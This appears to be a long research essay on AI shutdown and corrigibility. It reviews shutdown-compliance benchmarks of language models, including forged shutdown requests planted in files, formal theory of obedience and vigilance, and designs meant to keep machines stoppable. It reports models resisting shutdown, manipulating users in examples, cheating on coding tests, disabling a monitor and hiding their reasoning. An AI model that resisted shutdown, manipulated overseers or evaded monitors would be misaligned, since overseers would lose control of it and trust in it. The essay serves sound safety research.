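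A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and continuing to work all counted as non-compliance. No model complied in every test, and the non-compliance rate across all seven models was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid forged shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Here the correct response was to continue the task.

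| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Without signature check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

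The forged requests show that teaching obedience by example is difficult, because judges who reward a machine for stopping also have to teach it whose orders to obey. Without a signature check, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the four models that most often obeyed genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, but they also stopped most often for forged ones. Qwen ignored every forged request, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine ones.

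The signature check lets a model verify who sent a request, but some models confirmed the operator's signature and still didn't stop. This happened in 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all responses there. Some of the non-compliant responses may be less serious than they look, since in 18.5% of them the model agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work, but selected the option to postpone.

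The models' stated reasons for not complying varied with the type of task. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, while on SWE-chat the most common reason, at 25.8%, was that the task took priority. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. Another AI model assigned these labels based on what the tested models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

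The timing and wording of the request also mattered. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek failed to comply with 1.6% of requests made near the start of a task and 6.1% of those made near the end, while Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. An average over six requests can therefore be much lower than the failure rate for the one an operator uses.

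These rates can't show whether models have become more obedient since the maths tests. Grok 4.6 did far better in these tests than Grok 4 did in the maths tests, but Biyani and colleagues blocked the benchmark commands that models proposed and recorded only their responses. Models also couldn't influence whether or when the request arrived, so a model that would have persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. The tests therefore measure the first of the 2015 requirements, obeying the command, but not the second, which concerns preventing the command from being given.

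All the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, so the tests also don't cover a model that has acquired an unwanted goal in training. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. To estimate this risk, Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The average score was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for records of genuine use in a separate collection. Recorded conversations therefore seem to make more realistic tests, although the scores don't measure whether the tested models recognised the tests.

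### When a test result carries over

A test supports a guarantee only if good behaviour in the test carries over to real use. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, proved that it does under certain conditions. Their first result concerns a machine that comes close to maximising a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible score in the tested setting shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best score shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead". Two settings are similar if their rewards and the effects of their actions are nearly the same.

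A policy plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the machine can escape. For example, a software update might add a standby mode that differs from "off" only in having a tiny chance of waking up. The update is tiny by the measure of similarity, but a robot that chooses standby never shuts down. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make a system unsafe even if designers saw it behave safely in testing.

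The second result applies to systems such as language models and doesn't require a known reward function. It treats the model as a fixed rule for turning text into more text, and limits how far the probability of shutdown can fall when the input changes slightly. A test result could therefore give a numerical bound for similar inputs. But a bound from ordinary tests may be of little use in an emergency, when the inputs may be very different. Gunter and colleagues also allow a machine to resist for a while if it shuts down later, so their definition of safety is weaker than the 2015 requirement that a machine obey when the shutdown button is pressed.

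Both results assume a system that developers have already found to be safe. For a machine with a learned reward, the first also requires developers to know which reward function it learned, and the judgements did not settle this. The second requires the model to stay the same, but developers often train a model further after testing it.

Further training can affect shutdown behaviour even if the new data seem unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. They found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples. They searched with a small model, but 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect on all five other models they tried.

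They then asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and predict a side effect of each. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guesses. Only eight of the datasets came from the search for shutdown resistance, but 67% of all 64 increased it. Ye and colleagues suspect this is partly because the extra training made models answer questions about shutdown instead of giving a disclaimer or a standard refusal.

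That makes the finding weaker evidence about what a model would do if someone actually tried to switch it off. The models were also small, each test used a single answer, the increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. Still, even if new training data contain nothing about shutdown, developers can't assume that a model will keep its shutdown behaviour. They would need to repeat the tests after each round of training.

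## The formal properties a guarantee would need

Shutdown tests show how a system behaves with the errors it happens to have. A guarantee must also cover errors that nobody has found, so designers have to state which errors it covers and what will still be true if one of them occurs. Carey ended his paper on the sign-error games with three conditions for a value learner:

1. A small, verified module watches for shutdown commands and can override the system's actions.
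2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

He wanted all three to hold across a broad range of errors in the reward function, the prior and the set of available actions.

### From one model to a class of models

Let m stand for everything the system takes for granted, namely its reward function, its prior and its list of possible actions, and let m* be the correct version. The off-switch theorem applies only to m*. Carey's conditions apply to every m in a stated class, 𝓜, which contains m* and many faulty versions:

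For every m in 𝓜, a command leads to shutdown, and V_m(keep) − V_m(avoid) ≥ δ, with δ > 0

V_m(keep) is the expected value, under model m, of the system's best plan that leaves the module working and able to act. V_m(avoid) is the expected value of its best plan that removes, damages or evades the module. If the two values were equal, the system would have no incentive to avoid the module but might still do so, like the compensated machine that values both routes equally. The third condition rules out such ties.

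In Carey's detour game, when the human orders the risky path, a sound machine values the route past the button about 0.16 points more than the detour, but the faulty machine values it 0.07 points less. The override therefore meets the conditions for the correct model but fails them for another. That one failure refutes a claim that the conditions hold for every model, however rarely the error occurs. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same failures with trivial changes to his games, and that a wrong discount rate would cause related ones.

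### An obedient robot that does harm

Carey's conditions make a command effective, but they don't ensure that anyone gives the command when it is needed, or that stopping is safe. *Human Control*, which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt of DeepMind, adds these requirements. It models a shutdown as a chain of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the machine does before it receives any order. H is the human's request, where 0 means "shut down", and D₂ is the machine's response. S is 0 if the machine and all its subagents have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, on a scale where 0 is neutral.

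The notation do(H = 0) means that we set the request to "shut down" from outside, whatever she would otherwise have said. A machine is *obedient* if it always shuts down in that case:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Suppose a robot delivers parcels by road. A completed trip is worth 10 to its operator, a crash is worth −50, and stopping at the kerb is worth 0. On icy days, the brakes fail on 30% of trips. The robot stops whenever the operator tells it to, but its status screen always reads "brakes normal". She believes the screen and never gives the order, so an icy trip is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8 on average. The robot's perfect obedience doesn't help her, because she doesn't know she should stop it.

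The missing property is *vigilance*, which belongs to the human, although the machine can preserve or destroy it. She is vigilant if she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect stopping to be better than continuing:

If E[U | her information] < E[U_{S=0} | her information], then H = 0

U_{S=0} is the value of the outcome if the machine shuts down. The expectations are based on the machine's real behaviour, including that its screen always shows the same message. On an icy day, a vigilant operator can therefore learn nothing from the message and would stop every trip, for an average value of 0. If the screen were accurate, she could stop only the trips with faulty brakes, for an average value of 7.

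She needs enough information to avoid an expected loss, which may not require everything the robot knows. If the brakes failed on only 10% of trips, continuing would be worth 4 on average even with the useless screen. She could let every trip go ahead and still count as vigilant, although an accurate screen would raise the average to 9.

Now suppose the robot halts wherever it is, and halting in a traffic lane is worth −20. On an icy day with the useless screen, stopping is worse than continuing, which is worth −8. A vigilant operator lets the robot drive on and loses 8 points per trip, even though it would have obeyed an order to stop. A machine can avoid shutdown in this way by making itself too dangerous or too useful to switch off.

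Carey and Everitt therefore require the machine to be *cautious*, meaning that E[U_{S=0}] is at least 0. In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey gives the example of a machine juggling dynamite, where shutting the machine down would cause a disaster.

The formula for caution requires shutdown to be harmless only on average. If stopping were worth 3 on nine-tenths of the route, because some parcels had already arrived, and −20 on the rest, the average would be 0.7 and the robot would meet the requirement. To make shutdown safe everywhere, designers would have to impose the condition at each point on the route.

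### What the three properties guarantee together

A machine is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a machine never leaves her worse off than the neutral level on average. Where continuing looks worse than stopping, she orders a shutdown and the machine obeys, so she gets the value of stopping. Everywhere else, she expects at least as much from continuing. Caution ensures that stopping is worth at least 0, so

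E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

A weaker version requires obedience only to orders the human actually gives. A robot that would ignore an order at night passes this test if the human never gives one at night. The full version also covers orders she wouldn't normally give, which matters for an emergency button.

These definitions describe what a machine does, whereas the 2015 requirements describe its incentives. Testers can therefore check behaviour without seeing the machine's internal reasoning, but each result applies only to a particular human and situation. The definitions also permit some manipulation. For example, a machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still prefer to leave it on.

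Carey thinks vigilance is a better target than a ban on manipulation, unless someone can show that a non-manipulative machine will also keep people vigilant. This seems right for the delivery robot. A broken sensor might make its screen wrong without any attempt to deceive, and the operator would still fail to order the stop.

### Stopping without being told

Constant supervision is often impractical. A *shutdown-aligned* machine stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, given her information, whether or not she asks it to. If it is also cautious, it too leaves her at or above the neutral level on average. Every shutdown-instructable machine is shutdown aligned, but not vice versa.

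Carey and Everitt's counterexample is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to enjoy the conversation or dislike it. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she enjoys it and −1 if she dislikes it, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot manipulates her into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests. It stops exactly when she would want it to, so she gets 1/2 on average, the same as from an honest and obedient chatbot.

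The difference appears if she changes her mind and just wants the chatbot to do what she says. The manipulative version is now worth −1 to her, less than the 0 she would get from switching it off. A machine is *non-obstructive* if, for each change on a given list of changes to her goals and behaviour, she does at least as well with it as she would by shutting it down. Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as the underlying reason for wanting corrigible machines.

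According to the paper's central theorem, a machine is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the human vigilant. The proof also shows why the definitions require a probability of 1. If a machine might disobey in some situation, there is a possible human who gives the shutdown order there and suffers an arbitrarily large loss if the machine stays on. With a 0.1% chance of disobedience and a possible loss of a million points, she would lose 1,000 points on average.

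That is a strict standard, and all seven language models that Biyani and colleagues tested failed to meet it. A lower probability might be acceptable where designers can limit the damage. If the worst possible loss were 50 points, the same 0.1% chance would lower her average by at most 0.05.

Shutdown alignment leads to a weak form of obedience if the machine remains uncertain about what the human wants. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned machine that controls its own shutdown, and doesn't always shut down, must keep the human vigilant and follow her orders. The proof assumes that whenever she asks for a shutdown or isn't vigilant, the machine can't rule out that stopping would be better. A fully updated machine may be able to rule this out, and would then no longer need to obey her.

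The non-obstruction theorem covers a range of human goals, while Carey's earlier conditions cover a range of machine errors. A full guarantee would combine the two by showing that the system is shutdown instructable under every m in 𝓜.

### Which methods have these properties

Carey and Everitt examined three existing methods and proposed a fourth. They prove each result under a list of conditions.

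| Method | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | The human stays vigilant; the machine can still obey after its first action; either request is always possible; shutdown is harmless on average under every plan |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | The chosen plan is cautious and keeps the human vigilant; some obedient plan exists |
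| Assistance game | Shutdown alignment | The machine knows the human's values and what she has observed; it controls its own shutdown; she never orders an unnecessary one |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | Some plan has all three properties, and the machine can recognise it |

Jessica Taylor proposed *causal indifference* in 2016 to repair a gap in utility indifference, which gives a machine no reason to prepare for shutdown. Her version adds the machine's expected normal reward, if we set the request to "continue", to its expected shutdown reward, if we set the request to "shut down":

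E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

The machine can't gain by influencing the shutdown request, because the formula fixes the request in both terms. But the machine has to plan for both cases. In the earlier crane example, a plan with the stop code scores 10 + 0 = 10, and a plan without it scores 10.1 − 1,000 = −989.9, so the machine writes the code. For the same reason, causal indifference discourages it from building helpers that ignore shutdown commands.

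Neither method gives the machine a reason to keep the human informed. If honest brake reports took the delivery robot a little time, it would skip them, because they would only help the human make a better request, and both methods treat the request as fixed. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the human stays vigilant. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, where this assumption fails, a machine using either method manipulates the human. She gets −1/4 on average, less than she would get from a shutdown.

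Assistance games have a different weakness. In one example, a human wants one of three actions, and the machine can either listen to her or manipulate her and then work out what she really wanted. The machine is unsure which of two models describes how manipulation affects what she says.

| Machine's plan | Its preferred model is right | The other model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate her, then decode her request | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
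| Leave her alone and do what she says | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A machine that maximises her expected payoff manipulates her, because decoding works slightly better under the model it considers more likely. Doing what she says gives her a slightly lower payoff if that model is right, but works under both models. If 𝓜 contains both, only doing what she says guarantees her a positive payoff.

The fourth method, *constrained optimisation*, requires the machine to do its task as well as it can while remaining obedient and cautious and keeping the human vigilant. The proof follows immediately from the definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the human, so the machine would need her true reward function to check them exactly. Carey and Everitt concede that designers who had that function could simply program the machine to maximise it.

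They suggest some partial substitutes. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, and researchers could inspect a system's internal workings to detect lying. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could make a machine more cautious even if it doesn't fully know her values. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, says researchers still need a theory of how to give a machine an incentive to supply all the information a human needs to stay vigilant.

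### What the properties cost

If the delivery operator accidentally stops 5% of good trips and the robot always obeys, she loses an average of half a point per good trip. Full deference can also lower the payoff when the machine knows something the human doesn't, as in the File Deletion Game.

Vigilance requires either her attention or many unnecessary stops. Caution reduces performance even when no order comes. If the robot has to take a slower road with a hard shoulder, making a trip worth 8 instead of 10, she loses 2 points on every good trip.

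Thorstad calls such losses a *safety tax* and argues that researchers should find out how common shutdown resistance is, and what causes it, before deciding whether to accept the losses. He also limits the duty to shut down to stated circumstances, such as when the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This narrower duty would interfere less with ordinary work. It is a sensible description of what designers want, but it would be risky to let the machine judge when the duty applies. Carey's faulty machine sees no danger in the risky path, so it would conclude that the duty didn't apply.

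### What designers must still trust

Engineers may be able to verify Carey's first condition by inspecting the module and its connections to the motors. The other two conditions depend on how the rest of the system plans, and the errors may be in that part of the system. An incentive written into the reward function is as vulnerable to a sign error as a shutdown bonus is, so designers need to put it where the errors in 𝓜 can't affect it.

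A guarantee also has to define shutdown, since an abrupt stop can be dangerous and subagents may keep working. Carey and Everitt suggest that a machine should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. A small module can detect a shutdown command but may not be able to do both of these things.

### Describing errors nobody has found

Designers can describe a class of errors without listing its members. Suppose separate code limits the total reward from any plan to between −100 and 100, however badly programmers write the reward function. The rewards for any two plans therefore differ by at most 200 points. If the machine also gets 201 points for leaving the module working and within reach, it will prefer plans that do this under every reward function in the class and every prior over θ. A sound machine could earn these points while doing its job, so they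 wouldn't give it a reason to switch itself off.

This differs from the small incentive that Carey had in mind. The machine would sacrifice its entire task to protect the module, which could lead to the excessive precautions that Holtman warned about. The class also can't include every possible reward function, because without the limit, some faulty function would give more than 201 points for destroying the module.

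Errors in the machine's categories are harder to cover. If its software uses the same label for a connected module and an unplugged one, the machine could unplug the module and still collect the 201 points. A larger reward wouldn't help, because the machine can't tell the two states apart. Carey's conditions include errors in the set of actions, so designers would need an independent check that the machine's labels match what it physically does.

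Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe systems that meet his conditions within the assistance-game framework, but he didn't construct one. The capped-reward example makes this plausible when the errors are in the reward function and the prior, if the cap and the extra reward are correct. It supports the claim much less when the errors are in the action set. In 2023, Carey and Everitt reported that no existing algorithm gave machines an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples, and in 2024 Gunter and colleagues still described corrigibility as an open problem.

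## Designs that aim to have those properties

Four designs published since 2024 are meant to make a machine obey shutdown commands whatever it has learned about human values. They rank obedience above the task, change how the machine scores its actions, limit which outcomes it compares, or add a layer of preference that no task can outweigh. Carey's sign error is a good test for all of them. If the machine still obeys when its learned reward is faulty, the guarantee depends on some other component, which designers need to identify.

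### Five ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a machine five separate utilities:

1. *Deference:* +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access:* 0 if the chance that the off switch works stays the same, and down to −1 if it changes.
3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if every message the machine sends is true, otherwise −1.
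4. *Low impact:* 0 if an action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and down to −1 if it doesn't.
5. *Task:* the ordinary reward, limited to between −B and B.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease down the list, with gaps large enough to stop the task from outweighing the safety utilities:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B ÷ |c|) × α₅

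Here c is the low-impact score of an irreversible step. Suppose B is 10, c is −0.5 and the weights are 400, 150, 100, 50 and 1. The machine would lose 800 points on deference by acting without approval and could gain at most 150 + 200 + 50 + 20 = 420 on the other four utilities, so it waits.

Nayebi's design develops the capped-reward idea from the previous section. A sign error can make the task utility rank every action wrongly, but it can't change the total by more than 20 points. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and pursues the task only after meeting those requirements. The result holds for error-prone humans and for any division of information between human and machine, because deference no longer depends on whether asking is useful.

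The guarantee therefore holds even if the task reward is wrong, but only if the weights, the cap and the four safety utilities are right. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate the utilities in current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to estimate deference and automated fact-checking to estimate truthfulness. These estimates can also be wrong. The second utility is as vulnerable as the capped reward to software that confuses a connected switch with an unplugged one.

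Two of the definitions also have awkward consequences. The switch-access utility penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including an improvement. If a storm broke the gardening robot's radio receiver, the robot would lose points for repairing it. The other definition counts a machine that sends no messages as truthful. In the File Deletion Game, only the task utility would give the assistant a reason to name the type of code when it asked, so if that utility were faulty, the assistant might not tell the human.

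The machine also has to ask before every action. This is a serious drawback for a tidying robot, but reasonable for a machine that makes a few important decisions.

### How much error the ranking tolerates

Nayebi extends the single-round result to utilities that the machine has learned imperfectly. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the machine's policy falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, then

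Pr(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

A failure means acting without approval, switching off unprompted, lying or taking an irreversible step. C depends on the gaps between the weights and is about 0.21 in the example. With perfect planning and an error of at most 0.1 points, the bound is about 8%. That error limit is demanding on a scale where deference alone accounts for 800 points.

The theorem also assumes that the error limit holds in every possible situation, but the paper's abstract describes the error as a mean square, which averages over situations. A model could have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in an emergency.

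The multi-round theorem has a more serious limitation. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

2 × B_max × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

where B_max is the largest possible total in one round and γ is the discount factor. The margin against irreversible steps is always smaller than α₄, while the required gaps make B_max more than 4.5 times α₄. So γ ÷ (1 − γ) has to be below 1/9, and γ below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only machines that value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Larger weights don't help, because they increase B_max as well.

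The multi-round guarantee that the human ends up better off is weaker still. It requires the task utility in every safe situation to be at least B, which is also its maximum, so the utility must equal B, and the formula then allows no error. The single-round version is more useful. It follows from Carey and Everitt's theorem if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average.

Nayebi defines the action of creating a helper so that the helper inherits all five utilities. An attacker might overwrite those utilities, and no program can decide, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The paper contains no experiment, so it does not show that the five utilities work together in a trained system.

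### Scoring every action as a refusal

Nayebi outweighs the incentive to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove it from any goal the machine already has. It applies the scoring rule described earlier to every kind of update, including shutdown. The new reward is

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the machine accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses

Q is the long-run value the machine predicts under its original goal if it takes action a in state s and refuses any update. The bonus δ can be any positive number.

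The machine maximises only this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Its choices still reflect the long run, because Q does. But it has no later reward to protect, so it gains nothing further by keeping its present goal.

Carey's faulty machine, for instance, predicts 28 points from taking the risky path and refusing shutdown. Under the transformation, that choice still scores 28, while taking the path and accepting shutdown scores 28 + δ. The machine still takes the risky path, but it lets the human stop it on the way. The same holds if the error makes it predict 262 points.

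The main theorem covers every *basic* goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the machine holds. Once transformed, such a goal gives the machine no reason to avoid updates sent through approved channels, and the machine performs as well as it would under the original goal until the first request arrives. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the machine holds. The paper also proves that the machine will accept an interruption partway through an action.

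So the design can tolerate errors in the learned reward as long as the machine correctly predicts whether refusing will work. In the earlier example, going straight to the target was worth 10 and disabling the shutdown signal first was worth 9. If the machine doubts that refusing will work and expects to be shut down half the time anyway, it will value the direct route at 5 and disable the signal first, even though it is willing to accept any update that still gets through.

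Designers must therefore give the machine a way to refuse shutdown that works, or at least one that it predicts will work. Carey's override would stop the machine whatever it had decided, so a machine that knew about the override could not predict a successful refusal. The requirement is uncomfortable because, if training produced the transformed goal imperfectly, the machine would have both a reason to refuse and the means to do so.

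### Successors and experiments

A machine that accepts its own shutdown could still build a helper that doesn't. The paper's extension adds a penalty for creating such a helper, larger than the difference between the best and worst values the original goal can assign. It also scores plans as if the machine could refuse updates on behalf of all its helpers, so obedient helpers look no less useful than disobedient ones.

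The proof assumes a known list of actions that create disobedient agents. The paper suggests approximating this list, for now, with actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates. This approximation misses other ways to create a disobedient agent, such as copying an existing program or persuading someone else to build one. Designers would again have to list workarounds in advance, which the basic transformation was meant to avoid.

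In the first of two simulated grids, an agent could disable an approved shutdown channel, an unapproved one, or both. It was supposed to disable only the unapproved channel. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents that were trained ordinarily, rewarded for accepting updates, or hard-coded to accept them almost never did.

In the second grid, agents earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. The transformation came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for updates did nearly as well overall, but those agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and looked for supervised fruit to receive the update.

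In the third experiment, researchers gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, and the researchers told the three models that they would be shut down if the monitor detected an intention to cheat.

| Goal given to the models | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide their reasoning |
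|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is large, but the researchers described the transformed goal in the prompt instead of training the models on it, so the experiment mainly shows that these models could follow the description. The models also cheated as often as before. The transformation changes how a machine responds to being stopped but does not correct its other faults.

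### Comparing only runs of the same length

By Thornley's theorem, a machine that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent the press. He proposes training machines that lack such preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a complete run, from start to shutdown. The machine can prefer one five-day run to another but has no preference between a five-day run and a two-day run.

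Lacking a preference between two runs is different from valuing them equally. If a machine values a short run with one coin and a long run with three coins equally, it will prefer the long run once the long run has a fourth coin. A POST machine would still have no preference, so its neutrality, unlike utility indifference, doesn't depend on an exact balance.

Suppose a machine earns 5 coins in a one-day run and 10 in a two-day run, and the two lengths are equally likely. It can spend one coin to block the shutdown button, which raises the chance of the longer run to 90%.

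| | One-day run | Two-day run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Block the button | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

A machine that maximises its average score will block the shutdown button. A POST machine compares only runs of the same length, and blocking gives a worse result at both lengths, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley and colleagues describe two steps in this argument as plausible: that POST keeps a machine neutral about how long it runs, and that a neutral machine won't spend resources resisting shutdown.

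A wrong reward can make a POST machine behave badly during a run, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to prolong the run. The machine's neutrality, which comes from training, must be right. The machine also has no reason to keep its button working. It would take Carey's detour if the detour were slightly more rewarding than the route past the button for every length of run.

Helpers raise a similar difficulty. If designers counted only the machine's own running time, it could build a helper that kept collecting coins after the machine shut down. This would make the machine's run worth more without making it longer.

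*Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that such a machine treats even a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as a certainty. If the command had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the machine could give too much weight to what it would do in that case.

### Training machines to be neutral

The training method, called DReST, reduces a machine's reward each time it chooses a run length it has chosen before. Suppose each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the machine performs equally well at either of two lengths, relative to the time available. Over ten runs, always choosing the same length earns about 6.5 points, while choosing each length five times earns about 8.2. A machine that can't tell which lengths it chose before does best to pick one at random.

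Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained simulated agents and language models this way. As Thorstad explains, they used two measures:

- *Neutrality* = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length). With two possible lengths, it reaches its maximum of 1 when each has a 50% chance.
- *Usefulness* is the number of coins collected as a share of the most that anyone could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths the agent chooses.

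Cullen and colleagues found that on unfamiliar grids, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. They also tested two language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% in Qwen and from 53% to 0% in Llama.

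A post on the same project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results for four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt at transferring the behaviour to a new setting, but they are far from a guarantee. A model with a 0.30 probability of influencing its shutdown would do so often if it sampled its answers from those probabilities.

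### What neutral machines give up

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for people, because a machine can use the extra time to do good. In his example, a run on a small grid lasts two steps, but an agent can press a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid, but a neutral agent does this only half the time. Otherwise it takes the best route for a two-step run and misses the chance to collect both coins.

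If the short route reaches one coin and the longer run reaches two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and the ordinary agent gets 2. If the longer run reached 100 coins instead, the averages would be 50.5 and 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the longer run offers.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The mistake is to ignore that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as possible at each length but ignores its influence on the length.

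The usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss. Both agents in the example get a perfect score, because each collects as many coins as its run allows. The gains of 11% and 18% therefore don't show that neutral agents collect more coins in total. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and accept that total coins are closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. He interprets them as trading some competence for the shutdown behaviour they want.

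That may be a good trade when people decide how long the machine runs, because an owner who wants the garden finished can leave the robot on. The loss matters more when a machine has to keep itself going. If running out of power ended a run, a neutral robot would have no reason to detour to its charging dock, even with most of the garden still to plant. Designers would need to separate the interruptions a robot should prevent from the ones it should accept, and train it to tell them apart.

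### A command that no task can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the assistance game but changes the form of the machine's preferences. In its shutdown game, the human first says whether she wants the machine to shut down. The machine then chooses a task and decides whether to shut down.

The paper assumes that preferences about tasks are independent of preferences about shutdown, so the machine can add the two values. It proves that the machine will obey both "shut down" and "stay on" for every task only if the value of shutting down depends on which instruction it received. The simplest solution is a bonus, M, for following the instruction.

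The machine might fail to learn from examples how to respond to shutdown commands. If the data recorded whether people preferred shutdown but not what they had asked for, the machine would learn the majority preference, and would either always favour shutting down or always favour staying on. The paper therefore advises designers to build in this response and let the machine learn only the value of the tasks.

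The value of the tasks can still exceed a fixed bonus, as described earlier. If M is 30, a machine would give up one task worth 28 points, but not three worth 84 in total. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make the machine useless. Infinity plus 3 and infinity plus 28 are both infinite, so the machine couldn't tell a good task from a poor one.

The paper uses two numbers that the machine never adds. The first is 1 if the machine obeys the instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of the task. The machine compares the first numbers, and compares the second only if the first are equal. Obeying and doing nothing, (1, 0), therefore beats disobeying and earning a million points, (0, 1,000,000). Such preferences are *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. They are also *non-Archimedean*, because no number of gains at the lower level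 can add up to one at the higher level.

This design passes the sign-error test once the human has given the command. The faulty machine may value the risky path at 28, 54 or 262, but it only compares options that obey her. The design still depends on the built-in layer being correct and on the machine interpreting her instruction correctly.

The theorem doesn't cover what happens before the command, because its game begins with the instruction already fixed. In Carey's detour game, a machine that reaches the button may receive the order to shut down and end with (1, 0). If it takes the detour and never receives the order, it can end with (1, 28). The first number is the same either way, so the machine chooses by the second number, which is faulty, and takes the detour.

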